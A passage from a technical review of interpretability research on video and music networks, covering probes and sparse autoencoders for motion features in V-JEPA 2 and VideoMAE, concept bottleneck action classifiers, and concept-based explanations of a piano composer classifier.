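Speed and the size of the acceleration were readable from the earliest layers, but direction became reliably readable only about a third of the way through the network. In the large version of V-JEPA 2 (24 layers, numbered from 0), direction first became readable from single tokens between layers 7 and 8. At about the same depth, probes improved at distinguishing possible events from impossible ones, in which an object vanished, changed shape or reversed its path. Their accuracy rose from about 50%, the rate for guessing, to between 85% and 95% in all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, then declined towards the output. The smaller versions of VideoMAE-v2 showed no reliable rise.

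Static features could explain the early result for speed, because all the balls started within a square four metres wide in the middle of the floor and the fast ones got further from the centre. Temporal information could also explain it, because each token in V-JEPA 2 covers two successive frames and so contains a short displacement before the first layer has processed anything. The probe can't distinguish these explanations.

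The result for direction is harder to explain by positions. An average over tokens doesn't preserve the order of the frames, so static features would give the same average for a clip played forwards and backwards. Position does hint at direction for fast balls, because one that starts in the square and rolls to the right at 7 metres per second travels over four metres and spends most of the clip on the right. But the slowest balls travel only about 0.6 metres, and most of them stay inside the square whichever way they roll. Positions alone can therefore hardly explain the R² of 0.97 that Joseph and colleagues report for direction, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

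A probe that detects the direction of movement could be using positions combined with frame numbers. If a network has features for "ball on the left in an early frame" and "ball on the right in a late frame", a probe can compute the direction from them, although neither feature represents movement.

Two further experiments by Joseph and colleagues make a simple list of positions a less plausible explanation. In the first, a probe trained on one half of the picture also worked on the other half in layers past those where direction emerges, although positions learned in the first half would not help there. This isn't conclusive, since attention may by then have carried the ball's final position to every token. In the second, they blocked attention between nearby tokens in the layers where direction emerges. Blocking it within three patches in space and one step in time reduced the R² for direction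 from 0.97 to 0.14, while accuracy on still photographs hardly changed (33.7% to 33.1%). Blocking only the neighbours in space or only those in time left the R² at 0.95 and 0.94 respectively. The network evidently assembles the direction from neighbouring tokens. Joseph and colleagues don't report whether the ball's position was still readable after the blocking, which would have shown whether the damage was specific to movement.

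They also tried to change the direction of motion that the activations encode. Changing the activations along a single probe's direction had little effect. When they used 20 probes together, a separate probe trained on other clips read the desired direction of motion with an average error of 11.9 degrees, compared with 82.9 before. The direction of motion is thus spread over dozens of dimensions, whereas a CAV treats a concept as one vector. But they again measured the effect with a probe, so the experiment doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 would then predict a different path for the ball.

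The network also does not seem to use direction to judge whether an event is possible. Probes could first read direction and possibility at the same depth, but the subspaces they read them from overlapped no more than random subspaces of the same size.

### When the probe can compare frames itself

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compares probes of increasing strength on V-JEPA, VideoMAE, their successors and the video generator LTX-Video. The probes use the models' activations to predict whether a clip is physically plausible, rather than the speed or direction of motion. One benchmark, Minimal Video Pairs, pairs similar clips that have opposite answers, and a probe has to get both right. Random guessing would succeed on a quarter of the pairs. In the other, IntPhys2, each scene has two possible and two impossible clips, and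 a probe has to rate both possible clips above both impossible ones. Random ratings would do this for one scene in six.

The table gives the percentage of pairs or scenes that each probe got right at its best layer.

| Network and benchmark | Linear probe on averaged tokens | Nonlinear probe on averaged tokens | Probe with its own attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, Minimal Video Pairs | 47.5 (layer 24) | 87.7 (layer 32) | 95.0 (layer 24) |
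| VideoMAE, Minimal Video Pairs | 35.8 (layer 16) | 64.7 (layer 24) | 91.9 (layer 24) |
| V-JEPA, IntPhys2 | 48.4 (layer 32) | 45.8 (layer 24) | 64.7 (layer 16) |
| VideoMAE, IntPhys2 | 31.4 (layer 24) | 35.3 (layer 24) | 73.9 (layer 24) |

The probe with attention receives every token separately, so it can compare an object's position in different frames even if the network never has. VideoMAE's 73.9% on IntPhys2 may therefore be due largely to the probe, since probes on the averages scored less than half that. This explanation is weaker for V-JEPA on the pairs, where the nonlinear probe did nearly as well from averages alone. Punzo and colleagues also tested their probes on clips disturbed in time. This control can show that frame order matters, but not whether the network or the probe compared the frames.

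The results also make it harder to say where in a network physical information is, because the best layer seems to depend partly on how one measures it. In V-JEPA 2, the probe with attention did best at the last layer, layer 40, on both benchmarks. Joseph and colleagues, using different probes and an older benchmark, had found a decline towards the output in the same family of networks.

### Sparse autoencoders that flicker

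A probe combines many activations, so it can't show whether any single feature encodes movement. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) divides the activations into separate features, any of which might encode movement. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) found that standard SAEs work poorly on video because their features switch on and off between frames.

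Their SAE has a dictionary of 6,144 features. For each token, it keeps the 64 largest feature values and sets the rest to zero, a rule called TopK. It processes each token separately, regardless of which features were active in the previous frame. Suppose a feature for "hand" has a value of 2.01 and ranks 64th, just ahead of another feature at 2.00. Even if the picture hardly changes in the next frame, the two features can swap values. "Hand" then ranks 65th and drops from 2.01 to zero, and it may return a frame later.

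Dokme and Vishwanath measured this with the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between a feature's values in successive frames. It was 0.435 for the raw activations of DINOv2, an image network that they applied to each frame separately, and 0.277 for the SAE features. Smoothing the features afterwards raised the autocorrelation only to 0.280, and it reduced the share of actions that a linear probe recognised in Something-Something clips from 19.1% to 7.1%.

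They had more success with an additional loss during training, called a contrastive loss. If z(t, p) is the list of feature values for patch p in frame t, the loss for that patch is

−log [ exp(s(z(t, p), z(t+1, p)) / κ) / Σ_q exp(s(z(t, p), z(t+1, q)) / κ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity of two lists, and q runs over the patches in the training batch, including patches from other clips. κ controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar patches. The loss is low when a patch resembles the same place in the next frame more than it resembles other patches. The SAE can lower the loss by keeping the same features active from frame to frame, but activating the same features everywhere wouldn't lower it, because then all patches would look alike.

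Some versions also use grouping, which requires a fifth of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own.

| Features | Share of variation reconstructed (R²) | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Actions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 activations | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Standard SAE | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| Contrastive loss | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| Contrastive loss and grouping | 0.334 | 0.360 | 20.4% |
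| The same, tuned for steadiness | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0% |

The contrastive loss alone recovers little of the lost steadiness. Combined with grouping, it can make the features steadier than the raw activations, but the SAE then reconstructs only 28% of the activations' variation, compared with 45% for the standard SAE. The features leave out whatever the network encodes in the other 72%.

The contrastive loss also favours steady features over temporal ones. It compares the same place in successive frames, so it rewards features for things that stay put, such as a table top. A feature for leftward movement has to shift from patch to patch with the object, which the loss discourages. All the figures in the table come from DINOv2, which processes one frame at a time and so can't have temporal features. For VideoMAE, the loss made almost no difference to action recognition.

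Dokme and Vishwanath also found a fault in a common score for SAE features. The score uses the network's own activations to measure how similar the clips that most strongly activate a feature are. VideoMAE's features scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's about 0.36 because the two networks have different scales of similarity, not because VideoMAE's features are far more coherent. When Dokme and Vishwanath judged similarity with CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with text, both scored about 0.68. All twelve SAEs they compared scored between 0.668 and 0.683 with CLIP, so the corrected score barely distinguishes them. One would also need the score of randomly chosen clips to know whether 0.68 is high.

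With the contrastive loss, removing the ten features that the action probe weighted most heavily cut accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%, while removing ten random features had no such effect. With the standard SAE, removing the top ten cut accuracy only from 19.1% to 18.1%. The contrastive loss seems to concentrate the information the probe uses in a few features, although accuracy partly recovered, to 16.1%, when the top hundred were removed. The features were removed after DINOv2 had finished its computation, so the experiment tests only the probe and can't show what the network itself depends on.

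### A score that is zero for every static feature

Li and colleagues designed a test for single features that takes the coupling problem into account. They rendered 3,000 clips of a white ball moving across a plain grey background. Only the ball's position changes between frames, so a static feature can depend only on that position. For each frame, they recorded the feature's activation at the token containing the ball's centre, or zero if the ball was off the screen.

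They then compare this activation with a property of the movement, such as the ball's speed. If aₜ is the activation at step t, cₜ the speed, and ā and c̄ their averages over the T steps of a clip, the covariance for the clip is

C = (1/T) Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(cₜ − c̄)

C is positive if the activation tends to be higher when the ball is faster. In a single clip this may well happen by chance, because the ball may speed up just as it reaches a place the feature responds to. Li and colleagues therefore average C over many clips with different starting points.

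The test works because of how Li and colleagues choose the ball's starting points. They pick them at random, independently of the movement, from an area much larger than the screen, so that the ball is equally likely to be at any place on the screen at every step. In some clips it enters or leaves the picture, and in others it never appears. A static feature depends only on the ball's place, so its expected activation is the same number μ at every step.

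The proof takes two lines. The deviations cₜ − c̄ add up to zero within each clip, so subtracting ā makes no difference and

C = (1/T) Σₜ aₜ (cₜ − c̄)

Averaging over the starting points replaces every aₜ by μ, which gives

average C = (μ/T) Σₜ (cₜ − c̄) = 0

If the average over many clips differs from zero by more than chance allows, the feature can't be static.

Some balls have to start outside the screen, as a small example shows. The screen has three cells in a row, numbered 1 to 3, and a static feature is 1 when the ball is in cell 2 and 0 otherwise. The ball moves right at speeds of 0, 1 and 2, so at the three steps it is 0, 1 and 3 cells from its start. The average speed is 1, and the deviations from it are −1, 0 and 1. Starting positions from −2 to 3 are just enough to give every cell the same chance of containing the ball at every step.

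| Start | Ball's position at the three steps | Feature | Covariance with speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 5 | 1, 0, 0 | −1/3 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The feature's expected activation is 1/6 at every step, and the covariances average zero. If the ball started only on the screen, in cells 1 to 3, the expected activations would be 1/3, 1/3 and 0, because the ball has always left the screen by the third step. The average covariance would then be −1/9, and with enough clips the test would wrongly flag a position detector as temporal. A feature that outputs the ball's speed whenever the ball is visible has an average covariance of 1/3 over the six starts.

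The proof doesn't hold for correlation coefficients. These divide each clip's covariance by the spread of the activation in that clip, which gives some starting points more weight than others. Li and colleagues construct a static feature whose covariance averages zero but whose correlation averages −1/3.

### Traces of movement in most activations

The test works for any direction in activation space. Li and colleagues applied it to the individual activations of each network's last layer, which they call axes, and to the features of an SAE. They chose an SAE without the TopK rule because of the flickering that Dokme and Vishwanath described. They tested each axis and feature for speed, horizontal and vertical velocity, the size of the acceleration, and direction. One of the networks, TimeSformer, is a video transformer that computes attention over space and over time in separate steps.

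| Network | Axes flagged as temporal | SAE features flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, trained to classify actions | 92.1% | 109 of 6,144 |
| VideoMAE, without that training | 70.3% | 172 of 6,144 |
| TimeSformer | 55.5% | 13 of 6,144 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 28.7% | 62 of 8,192 |
| DINOv2 | 0% | 0 of 6,144 |

DINOv2 is the control because it can't combine frames, and the test found no non-static features in it. The video networks do have such features, something the probes had only made plausible.

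An axis can pass the test even if it is almost entirely about appearance, so the high percentages don't mean that most of a network's activations are about movement. In artificial activations with a known composition, the test flagged all 20 directions in which movement made up just 0.01% of the squared length, and none of the 200 directions without any movement. The numbers for SAE features are misleadingly low, because most of these features never responded to a white ball on grey. In the trained VideoMAE, 637 features gave a usable result, and 109 of those, about one in six, passed.

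The test also supports the layer results of Joseph and colleagues. In the large V-JEPA 2, Li and colleagues flagged 51% of the axes at layer 5, 84% at layer 11 and 29% at the last layer, so information about movement seems to peak in the middle. Between layers 5 and 11, the number of axes flagged for horizontal velocity rose from 40 to 277 and for vertical velocity from 29 to 124, while the number for speed rose only from 214 to 327. The larger rise for velocity fits with direction becoming readable at layers 7 and 8. Some features were already temporal at layer 5, so the early readings of speed needn't have come from positions alone.

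Such comparisons between kinds of movement are only suggestive, however, because the test can show that a feature is temporal but not which temporal concept it represents. A feature flagged for velocity may encode something else that varies with it. Li and colleagues chose movements for which their five properties were almost uncorrelated, but they prove that this can't be done for every property at once. With eight time steps, some other property always has a covariance with velocity of at least 6/7 of velocity's own variance.

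It may not even show that the feature is about movement. By their definition, a static feature can't depend on the frame number, but transformers receive information about each token's position in time. Suppose a feature in the three-cell example equals the current frame number whenever the ball is visible. Its average covariance with speed is 1/3, the same as the speed feature's, because the ball gets faster during the clip. DINOv2 can't reveal this problem because it processes frames without their numbers.

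In three of the four video networks, far more axes were flagged for acceleration than for any other property, and Li and colleagues can't explain why. One possible cause is the frame number, which isn't among the properties they made uncorrelated. If the ball tended to accelerate more at one end of the clips than at the other, features that track time would be flagged for acceleration.

The test also misses some features. A feature that varies nonlinearly with speed can have zero covariance with it, and a moving ball can't reveal features that respond to a hand closing or a scene getting brighter.

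### Erasing the temporal features

A network may contain a temporal feature without using it. Li and colleagues tested whether the network used the flagged SAE features by removing their directions from the activations and measuring how many clips it still classified correctly. They used 1,740 clips from Something-Something, ten for each of its 174 actions. For comparison, they removed equally many features of other kinds, including the "least temporal" features, which had responded to the ball with a covariance close to zero.

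| Network | Features removed | Intact | Without temporal features | Without least temporal features | Without random unflagged features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE | 109 | 62.9% | 57.2% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 62 | 68.1% | 57.8% | 54.0% | 56.2% |
| TimeSformer | 16 | 49.5% | 46.0% | 45.5% | 49.0% |

Removing the temporal features reduced accuracy the most only in VideoMAE, where the difference from the other removals was about 52 clips. V-JEPA 2 lost more accuracy without its least temporal features than without its temporal ones. These two removals had nearly the same effect in TimeSformer.

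Many actions in Something-Something can be guessed partly from what is in the picture, so Li and colleagues also tested the networks on 35 pairs of actions that differ in their movement, such as pushing something from left to right or from right to left. When choosing between the two labels in a pair, the intact networks were right for 91% to 95% of the clips. Removing the temporal features lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points in VideoMAE, 1.7 in V-JEPA 2 and 1.1 in TimeSformer, while removing random features lowered it by 0.9, 2.2 and 0.1 points respectively.

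One explanation is that the networks' final classifiers themselves compare frames. If one static feature indicates that the ball is at x in the first frame and another indicates that it is further left in the second, the classifier can choose "right to left". Li and colleagues consider this likely and point to earlier research in which DINOv2 did respectably on the same dataset. Dokme and Vishwanath got 17.4% from DINOv2 with a linear probe, compared with 0.6% for guessing, which also shows that single-frame features help somewhat with these actions.

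The removal may also have been incomplete. Joseph and colleagues needed 40 to 50 features to account for direction in the middle of V-JEPA 2 and up to 80 near the output. The 62 features that Li and colleagues removed from this network cover several kinds of movement and include only features that a rolling ball activated. Enough information about direction may have remained for the classifier to use.

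Some single features affect the output. For pairs of opposite actions, Li and colleagues set one feature at a time to an extreme value and counted the cases in which the model's prediction switched to the opposite action for at least half of the clips. One temporal feature in VideoMAE switched 62% of the clips between "turning the camera left" and "turning the camera right". Over 20 pairs, they found six such cases among VideoMAE's temporal features and none among an equal number of its least temporal features. The corresponding counts were five and four in V-JEPA 2, and three and four in TimeSformer.

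The evidence that a network uses temporal features is therefore strongest for the VideoMAE trained to classify actions, where the erasure, the opposing pairs and the switched labels all support that conclusion. However, the effects are small, and the values used for switching were far outside the normal range. V-JEPA 2 has the most detailed evidence that movement can be read from a network, but there is still no good evidence that its classifier depends on temporal features more than on others.

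## Action recognisers that decide through named concepts

In the networks examined so far, it was easier to find movement in the activations than to connect it with the answer. A concept bottleneck model builds in that connection, because its final layer receives only the scores of named concepts. Someone first has to choose those concepts. The original bottleneck models took their radiologists' signs and bird attributes from existing lists, but no such list exists for the ways a body can move.

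Words describe objects and places well enough, but a written description of how the torso turns in a baseball swing is long and hard to picture, even though most people recognise the swing at once. Lee and colleagues call knowledge of such movements tacit, meaning that people understand and use it but struggle to put it into words.

### Poses in place of words

In *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words*, Lee and colleagues present DANCE, a bottleneck model that shows its movement concepts as short sequences of human poses. To find these concepts, a program selects key frames in each training video by comparing pixel values and cuts a short clip around each one. A pose estimator then marks the body's joints in every frame of the clip, leaving out clothing and background. Lee and colleagues discard sequences in which the estimator had low confidence or the joint positions jumped, then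 cluster the rest across the whole training set. Each cluster is one concept, illustrated by the sequence nearest its centre. A video has the concept if any of its clips falls in the cluster.

The object and scene concepts come from the language model GPT-4o, which lists the objects and places that usually go with each action. Near-duplicates and phrases too similar to the action's name are removed. A vision-language network, which turns videos and texts into vectors in the same space, then scores how well each training video matches each remaining phrase, so nobody has to label the videos by hand.

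DANCE starts from a pretrained video network that stays frozen. A linear layer learns to predict the pose, object and scene labels from that network's output. Lee and colleagues then freeze this layer too and train a final linear layer on its concept scores alone, with a penalty that favours small and zero weights. A concept's contribution to an answer is its score multiplied by its weight. For one video of a bench press, the three largest contributions came from a lowering movement, a lifting movement and the object "bench".

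DANCE was tested on four video datasets: KTH, Penn Action (sports clips), UCF-101 (101 actions), and HAA-100 (a reduced version of the human action dataset HAA500). The table gives the percentage of clips classified correctly.

| Model | KTH | Penn Action | HAA-100 | UCF-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted classifier | 89.7 | 97.8 | 73.5 | 88.4 |
| DANCE | 91.1 | 98.1 | 70.7 | 87.5 |
| Same objects and scenes, movements described by GPT-4o | 89.9 | 97.7 | 65.3 | 83.7 |

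The bottleneck lowers the score by at most 2.8 points. The last row is a good test of the poses because only the movement concepts differ. Replacing poses with words lowers the score by 5.4 points on HAA-100 and 3.8 on UCF-101, but by very little on the two easier datasets.

Poses suit sport and exercise better than they suit video in general. All four datasets show people whose body movements are characteristic of the action, but in Something-Something, a pose sequence wouldn't reveal whether a ball fell into a box or behind it.

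Lee and colleagues also ran two user studies. In the first, participants watched a video with two explanations, one from DANCE and one from a rival method, and judged on a five-point scale which better helped them understand why the model had predicted the action. The rivals were Kowal and colleagues' VTCD and two bottleneck models, one using concepts written by GPT-4o and the other using expert-defined attributes for UCF-101. In each comparison, more than 70% of the answers favoured DANCE. These ratings measure how helpful an explanation seems, which can differ from how accurate it is, as with the heatmaps that Kim and colleagues tested.

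In the second study, participants rated how well a movement concept matched the six clips that activated it most strongly. Poses scored 4.3 out of 5 on average, the experts' attributes 3.4 and GPT-4o's descriptions 2.3. This study is more informative than the first because participants could compare the concept with the clips. However, it used only one randomly chosen concept per method, so chance could explain part of the gap.

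### Scoring concepts over time

DANCE gives one score per concept for the whole video, so a user learns that a lifting movement mattered but not when. In *Concepts in Motion*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) divide the video into windows, usually of 16 frames, and score every concept in each window. The concepts in their model, MoTIF, are all words. The language model Qwen 3 receives sampled training windows and the name of the action, then lists the objects and actions it finds. A vision-language network compares each window with each word to produce the scores.

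An ordinary transformer would mix these series, and a value labelled "bow" would soon contain information about "arrow" and "grass". MoTIF therefore gives each concept its own attention. The score for "bow" in window 5 can draw on the scores for "bow" in all the other windows, but not directly on the score for "arrow" in any of them. After a rescaling of each concept, a linear layer turns the scores in each window into scores for the classes. If sₜ is the score of the predicted class in window t, the weight of that window in the explanation is

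πₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σᵤ exp(sᵤ)

If three windows have scores of 1, 3 and 1, their weights are about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, so the explanation depends mainly on the second window. Multiplying each concept's score in that window by its class weight shows which concepts contributed.

This doesn't necessarily show when the concept was visible. In a video of someone making a sandwich, the evidence for "bagel" was concentrated in a few windows, but attention spread it to the others, where it also contributed to the answer. Knab and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting the attention maps without also considering the concept's presence in each window and its contribution to the class.

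The MoTIF paper reports tests on Something-Something, UCF-101, HMDB51 (also short action clips) and Breakfast (longer videos of people preparing food). The table compares MoTIF's accuracy (%) with that of a bottleneck that averages the same video features over time, and with that of the best unrestricted network listed in the paper.

| Dataset | Classes | Averaged over time | MoTIF | Unrestricted |
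|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 10 | 75.8 | 87.5 | 62.0 |
| HMDB51 | 51 | 77.8 | 83.0 | 88.1 |
| UCF-101 | 101 | 97.5 | 98.0 | 99.6 |
| Something-Something | 174 | 33.6 | 40.4 | 76.8 |

The unrestricted networks have different designs and training, so the last column is only a rough guide. The 62.0% on Breakfast comes from a network published in 2021. The 36-point gap on Something-Something is too large for such differences alone to explain. Some of it comes from keeping concepts separate, since allowing attention to mix them raised accuracy on this dataset by up to 10.1 points. Adding action words to a list of objects also raised accuracy, from 33.8% to 37.3% with a smaller version of the vision-language network, but words like "push" and "drop" evidently leave out much of what distinguishes one label from another.

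MoTIF also does better than DANCE on the two datasets both were tested on, reaching 98.0% on UCF-101 and 89.9% on HAA-100. This is weak evidence about whether words or poses make better concepts, because the underlying networks differ. With a smaller vision-language network, MoTIF got 88.5% on UCF-101 and 61.3% on HAA-100, the latter nine points below DANCE.

To test whether MoTIF uses the order of events, Knab and colleagues shuffled the windows. On artificial sequences whose class depended only on order, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 21.1%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. On real videos, accuracy hardly changed, falling by at most 0.2 points on UCF-101, 2.1 on Breakfast and 2.8 on HMDB51, and by about 3 on Something-Something. MoTIF can therefore learn order when nothing else distinguishes the classes, but on these datasets it recognises actions mostly by which concepts occur. However,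 shuffling windows keeps the frames inside each window in order, so the test can't rule out that the vision-language network picks up short movements within a window.

The timing matters more for explanations of long videos. On Breakfast, a window's four most important concepts overlapped with those of the whole video by 67% on average, compared with 92% on UCF-101. Predictions rarely depended on a single moment, though. When Knab and colleagues set the four most influential scores to zero, each for one concept in one window, 89% of the predictions on Breakfast and 81% on HMDB51 stayed the same. This may be because neighbouring windows supplied the same evidence.

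Eight people also rated explanations with and without concepts tied to a particular time window. They preferred explanations with these concepts in 55.6% of 72 ratings and those without in 23.6%, so the timing seems somewhat useful to readers.

### A concept mixture for any task

DANCE and MoTIF both learn a fixed list of actions. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, instead rewrite the output of a vision-language network as a mixture of concepts that can serve different tasks. Their method, GRACE, compares a clip's vector with the vectors of up to 2,139 verbs and nouns taken from video captions. A small learned network turns down the irrelevant ones, and the method converts the result into weights w that are positive and add up to one. The rebuilt vector is

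z̃ = wᵀ C Q

where the rows of C are the word vectors and Q is a learned rotation (or reflection). Training doesn't require z̃ to equal the original. It requires the rebuilt vector to be closer to its own original than to those of other clips, and the similarities between clips to stay about the same.

Peirone and colleagues tested GRACE against human judgement on ConVisBench, in which people rated 610 pairs of videos for similarity in main action, subjects, objects, location and order of actions. They compared these ratings with the distance between the two videos' concept weights. The average rank correlation was 0.563, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The same vision-language network without the decomposition reached 0.517.

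They think the improvement comes from the bottleneck filtering out noise. But the two figures come from different procedures. They got 0.517 by matching each video with the other video's caption, and 0.563 by comparing the two videos' concept weights directly. With the caption procedure, GRACE's correlation was only 0.415. They don't report a direct comparison of the two original video vectors, which would show whether the concepts helped.

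GRACE produces one set of weights per clip, and Peirone and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't model how concepts change over time. It still correlated at 0.516 with the human ratings for order of actions. GRACE would give "open, pour, stir" the same weights in any order, so the correlation is probably due to videos with similar actions and objects also tending to have similar sequences. A good correlation with human ratings of order therefore doesn't show that a method represents order.

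The rebuilt vectors also lose information about actions. On Charades-Ego, a dataset of everyday activities, mean average precision fell from 31.3% to 26.0%. GRACE scored 77.9 out of 100 for preserving the original predictions when choosing the clip that fits a description, but only 35.2 when recognising actions.

### What a score can carry besides its name

The main objection to all three models is that a concept's score may contain more information than its name suggests. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on concept bottlenecks, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) explain that the design assumes the input gives no further information about the label once the concepts are known. If the list of concepts is incomplete, the missing information is either lost, which lowers accuracy, or leaks through the scores. DANCE's small loss of accuracy could mean that its list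 of concepts is nearly complete or that its scores leak the missing information.

Leakage can occur even when no single score looks wrong. Suppose a video network outputs two numbers, a for the speed of an arm and b for the colour of a shirt. The concept layer computes "bench" as a + b and "gym" as a − b. Subtracting "gym" from "bench" gives 2b, so the final layer can use the colour of the shirt although neither concept's name refers to it. In general, a linear concept layer with as many independent concepts as the network has outputs removes no information.

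Knab and colleagues tested MoTIF on HMDB51 and found that accuracy rose from 49.4% with 27 concepts to 64.3% with 128 and 68.5% with 511. They suggest that a more diverse list represents the videos more completely. Leakage would also make accuracy rise as the list grows, whatever the words mean. Testing lists of unrelated words of the same lengths would help to tell the two explanations apart.

Both papers on action recognition edit the concepts and observe how the prediction changes. With MoTIF, setting the four most influential concepts to zero throughout the video left only 2.8% of predictions unchanged on Breakfast and 14.2% on HMDB51, compared with over 90% for four random concepts. Manual edits to at most four concepts corrected 80% and 83% of the errors in samples of 30 clips, all chosen because the right answer was already among the top five predictions. With DANCE, switching off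 the concept "table tennis club" changed a wrong prediction of "table tennis shot" to the correct "cricket shot".

The design already guarantees that the answer depends on the scores. These edits show that it depends on a few of them, but not what those scores stand for. For example, MoTIF mistook a person applying lipstick for someone shaving a beard, and setting the "barber chair" score to zero corrected the error. The video showed no barber chair, and the score was high because the person was sitting down.

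An edit to DANCE is more revealing because Lee and colleagues made it on videos with altered backgrounds. They found that a relevant movement concept was active for volleyball spikes but had a weight of zero in the final layer. Raising the weight to 1 corrected 98 clips and caused one new error. The concept's score must have retained useful information without the usual background, which suggests that it reflected more than the volleyball court. They also played a video of a full-body bow backwards. DANCE classified it as a burpee, partly because of a standing-up movement concept, so at least in this example its movement scores depended on the direction of time.

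Such checks are necessary because labelling concepts separately doesn't guarantee that each score measures only its own concept. DANCE computes its movement, object and scene scores from the same video features. If everyone who lifts a barbell in the training videos is in a gym, the concept layer can learn to predict "lifting" from the gym. Freezing the concept layer before training the final layer at least prevents the action labels from altering the concepts.

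MoTIF measures how much its concepts mix. A small change to one concept's input altered the others by an average of 0.14% as much as it altered that concept, compared with 6.82% in a version designed to let concepts interact. This confirms that the attention keeps the concepts' series separate, but any leakage in the original similarity scores happens before that stage.

Knab and colleagues also looked for concepts that repeat the answer. With one vision-language network, the top concept in 90.3% of explanations on HMDB51 closely resembled the name of some class, and in 59.0% it resembled the predicted class. A user learns little from being told that a clip shows "shoot bow" because of "shooting a bow". When they removed all such concepts and retrained, MoTIF kept its lead over the time-averaged bottleneck on three datasets and was about level on UCF-101. The lead therefore doesn't depend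 on these concepts, but the other bottleneck could leak in the same way, so the comparison can't show that the remaining names are accurate.

For GRACE, Peirone and colleagues varied how freely the model could transform the word vectors before rebuilding the clip's vector. More freedom preserved the original predictions better but made the weights agree less with human ratings. With no transformation, the weights' correlation with human ratings was 0.539 and the score for preserving the original predictions in the clip-choosing task was 67.1. An unrestricted linear transformation lowered the correlation to 0.483 and raised the score to 79.9. The rotation fell between the two, with a correlation of 0.510 and a score of 77.9.

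Peirone and colleagues also set the strongest concept to zero in several pairs of videos, and the similarity between the videos hardly changed. They interpret this as robustness, since the videos still had the same subject or location. For MoTIF, Knab and colleagues count a large change after the same kind of edit as a success. Both interpretations can be reasonable, because one task compares whole videos and the other picks a single label. The effect of an edit therefore can't show by itself whether a concept score is good.

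A more direct check would compare the scores with people's judgements of what each clip contains. DANCE's second user study comes closest, but it used only clips in which the concept was the most active. Small differences between low scores could still carry leaked information in clips that no participant saw.

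## Musical concepts in a composer classifier

The twist of a baseball swing is hard to put into words, but musicians have names for many patterns that unfold over time. One is the Alberti bass, an accompaniment in which the left hand plays the notes of a chord one after another, for example C–G–E–G. An explanation of a music network could use these names, but the older methods only identify places in the network's input.

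That input is usually a spectrogram or a piano roll. A spectrogram is a picture with time on one axis, frequency on the other and energy shown as brightness. A piano roll has one row for each of the piano's 88 keys and marks when each key sounds. A heatmap can highlight cells in either picture, but a musician learns little from it. One bright cell of a spectrogram may contain energy from a voice, a guitar and a drum, because simultaneous sounds add up, whereas an object in a photograph usually hides whatever is behind it. A piano roll keeps the notes apart, but each note still belongs to several patterns. The G in C–G–E–G is part of the Alberti bass, of a C major chord and of the chord progression that the melody also follows. Highlighting the G doesn't show which of these patterns mattered, and nobody could recognise any of them from one note.

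### Three concepts and thirteen composers

In *Concept-Based Techniques for "Musicologist-friendly" Explanations in a Deep Music Classifier*, Foscarin, Hoedt and colleagues (2022) were the first to apply concept-based explanation to trained music networks. They retrained an existing classifier that predicts the composer from 20 seconds of piano music. They used 667 pieces by 13 composers, 462 for training and 205 for validation, from MAESTRO, a collection of piano performances in MIDI, a format that records which keys the pianist pressed, when and how hard. The classifier was a ResNet-50, a convolutional network designed for images. It took a piano roll of 88 keys by 400 time steps as input and reached 93% accuracy.

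Foscarin and colleagues built their own concept examples because no search engine can supply excerpts that share an Alberti bass and nothing else. They used 30 excerpts of about 25 seconds for each of three concepts. For the Alberti bass, a semi-professional pianist composed the excerpts and varied the key, the tempo and the right-hand part as much as possible. For "difficult to play", they took pieces by several composers that the music publisher G. Henle ranks as difficult. For "contrapuntal texture", in which several independent melodies sound at once, they used performances of Bach fugues that the network hadn't seen in training.

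The comparison inputs were ten sets of random excerpts from MAESTRO. Foscarin and colleagues trained one CAV against each set, at the network's penultimate layer, and computed the TCAV scores for every composer. They accepted a result only if a t-test gave a p-value below 0.05/13, or about 0.004, to correct for testing 13 composers. With three concepts there were 39 tests, so correcting for all of them would require a threshold of about 0.001.

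| Concept | Raises the score for | Lowers the score for | No consistent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberti bass | Bach, Haydn, Mozart, Beethoven, Brahms | Chopin, Liszt, Debussy, Scriabin, Rachmaninoff | Scarlatti, Schubert, Schumann |
| Difficult to play | Schumann, Liszt, Scriabin, Rachmaninoff | Bach, Haydn, Mozart | Scarlatti, Beethoven, Schubert, Chopin, Brahms, Debussy |
| Contrapuntal texture | Bach, Mozart | Schubert, Chopin, Liszt, Debussy | Scarlatti, Haydn, Beethoven, Schumann, Brahms, Scriabin, Rachmaninoff |

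Much of this agrees with music history. The Alberti bass belongs to the classical period of Haydn and Mozart, Bach is famous for counterpoint, and Liszt and Rachmaninoff are hard to play. But the Alberti bass also counts towards Bach, who wrote before that period, and Brahms, who wrote after it. Foscarin and colleagues call these results counter-intuitive, but add that similar patterns occur in both composers' works.

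### What else the examples have in common

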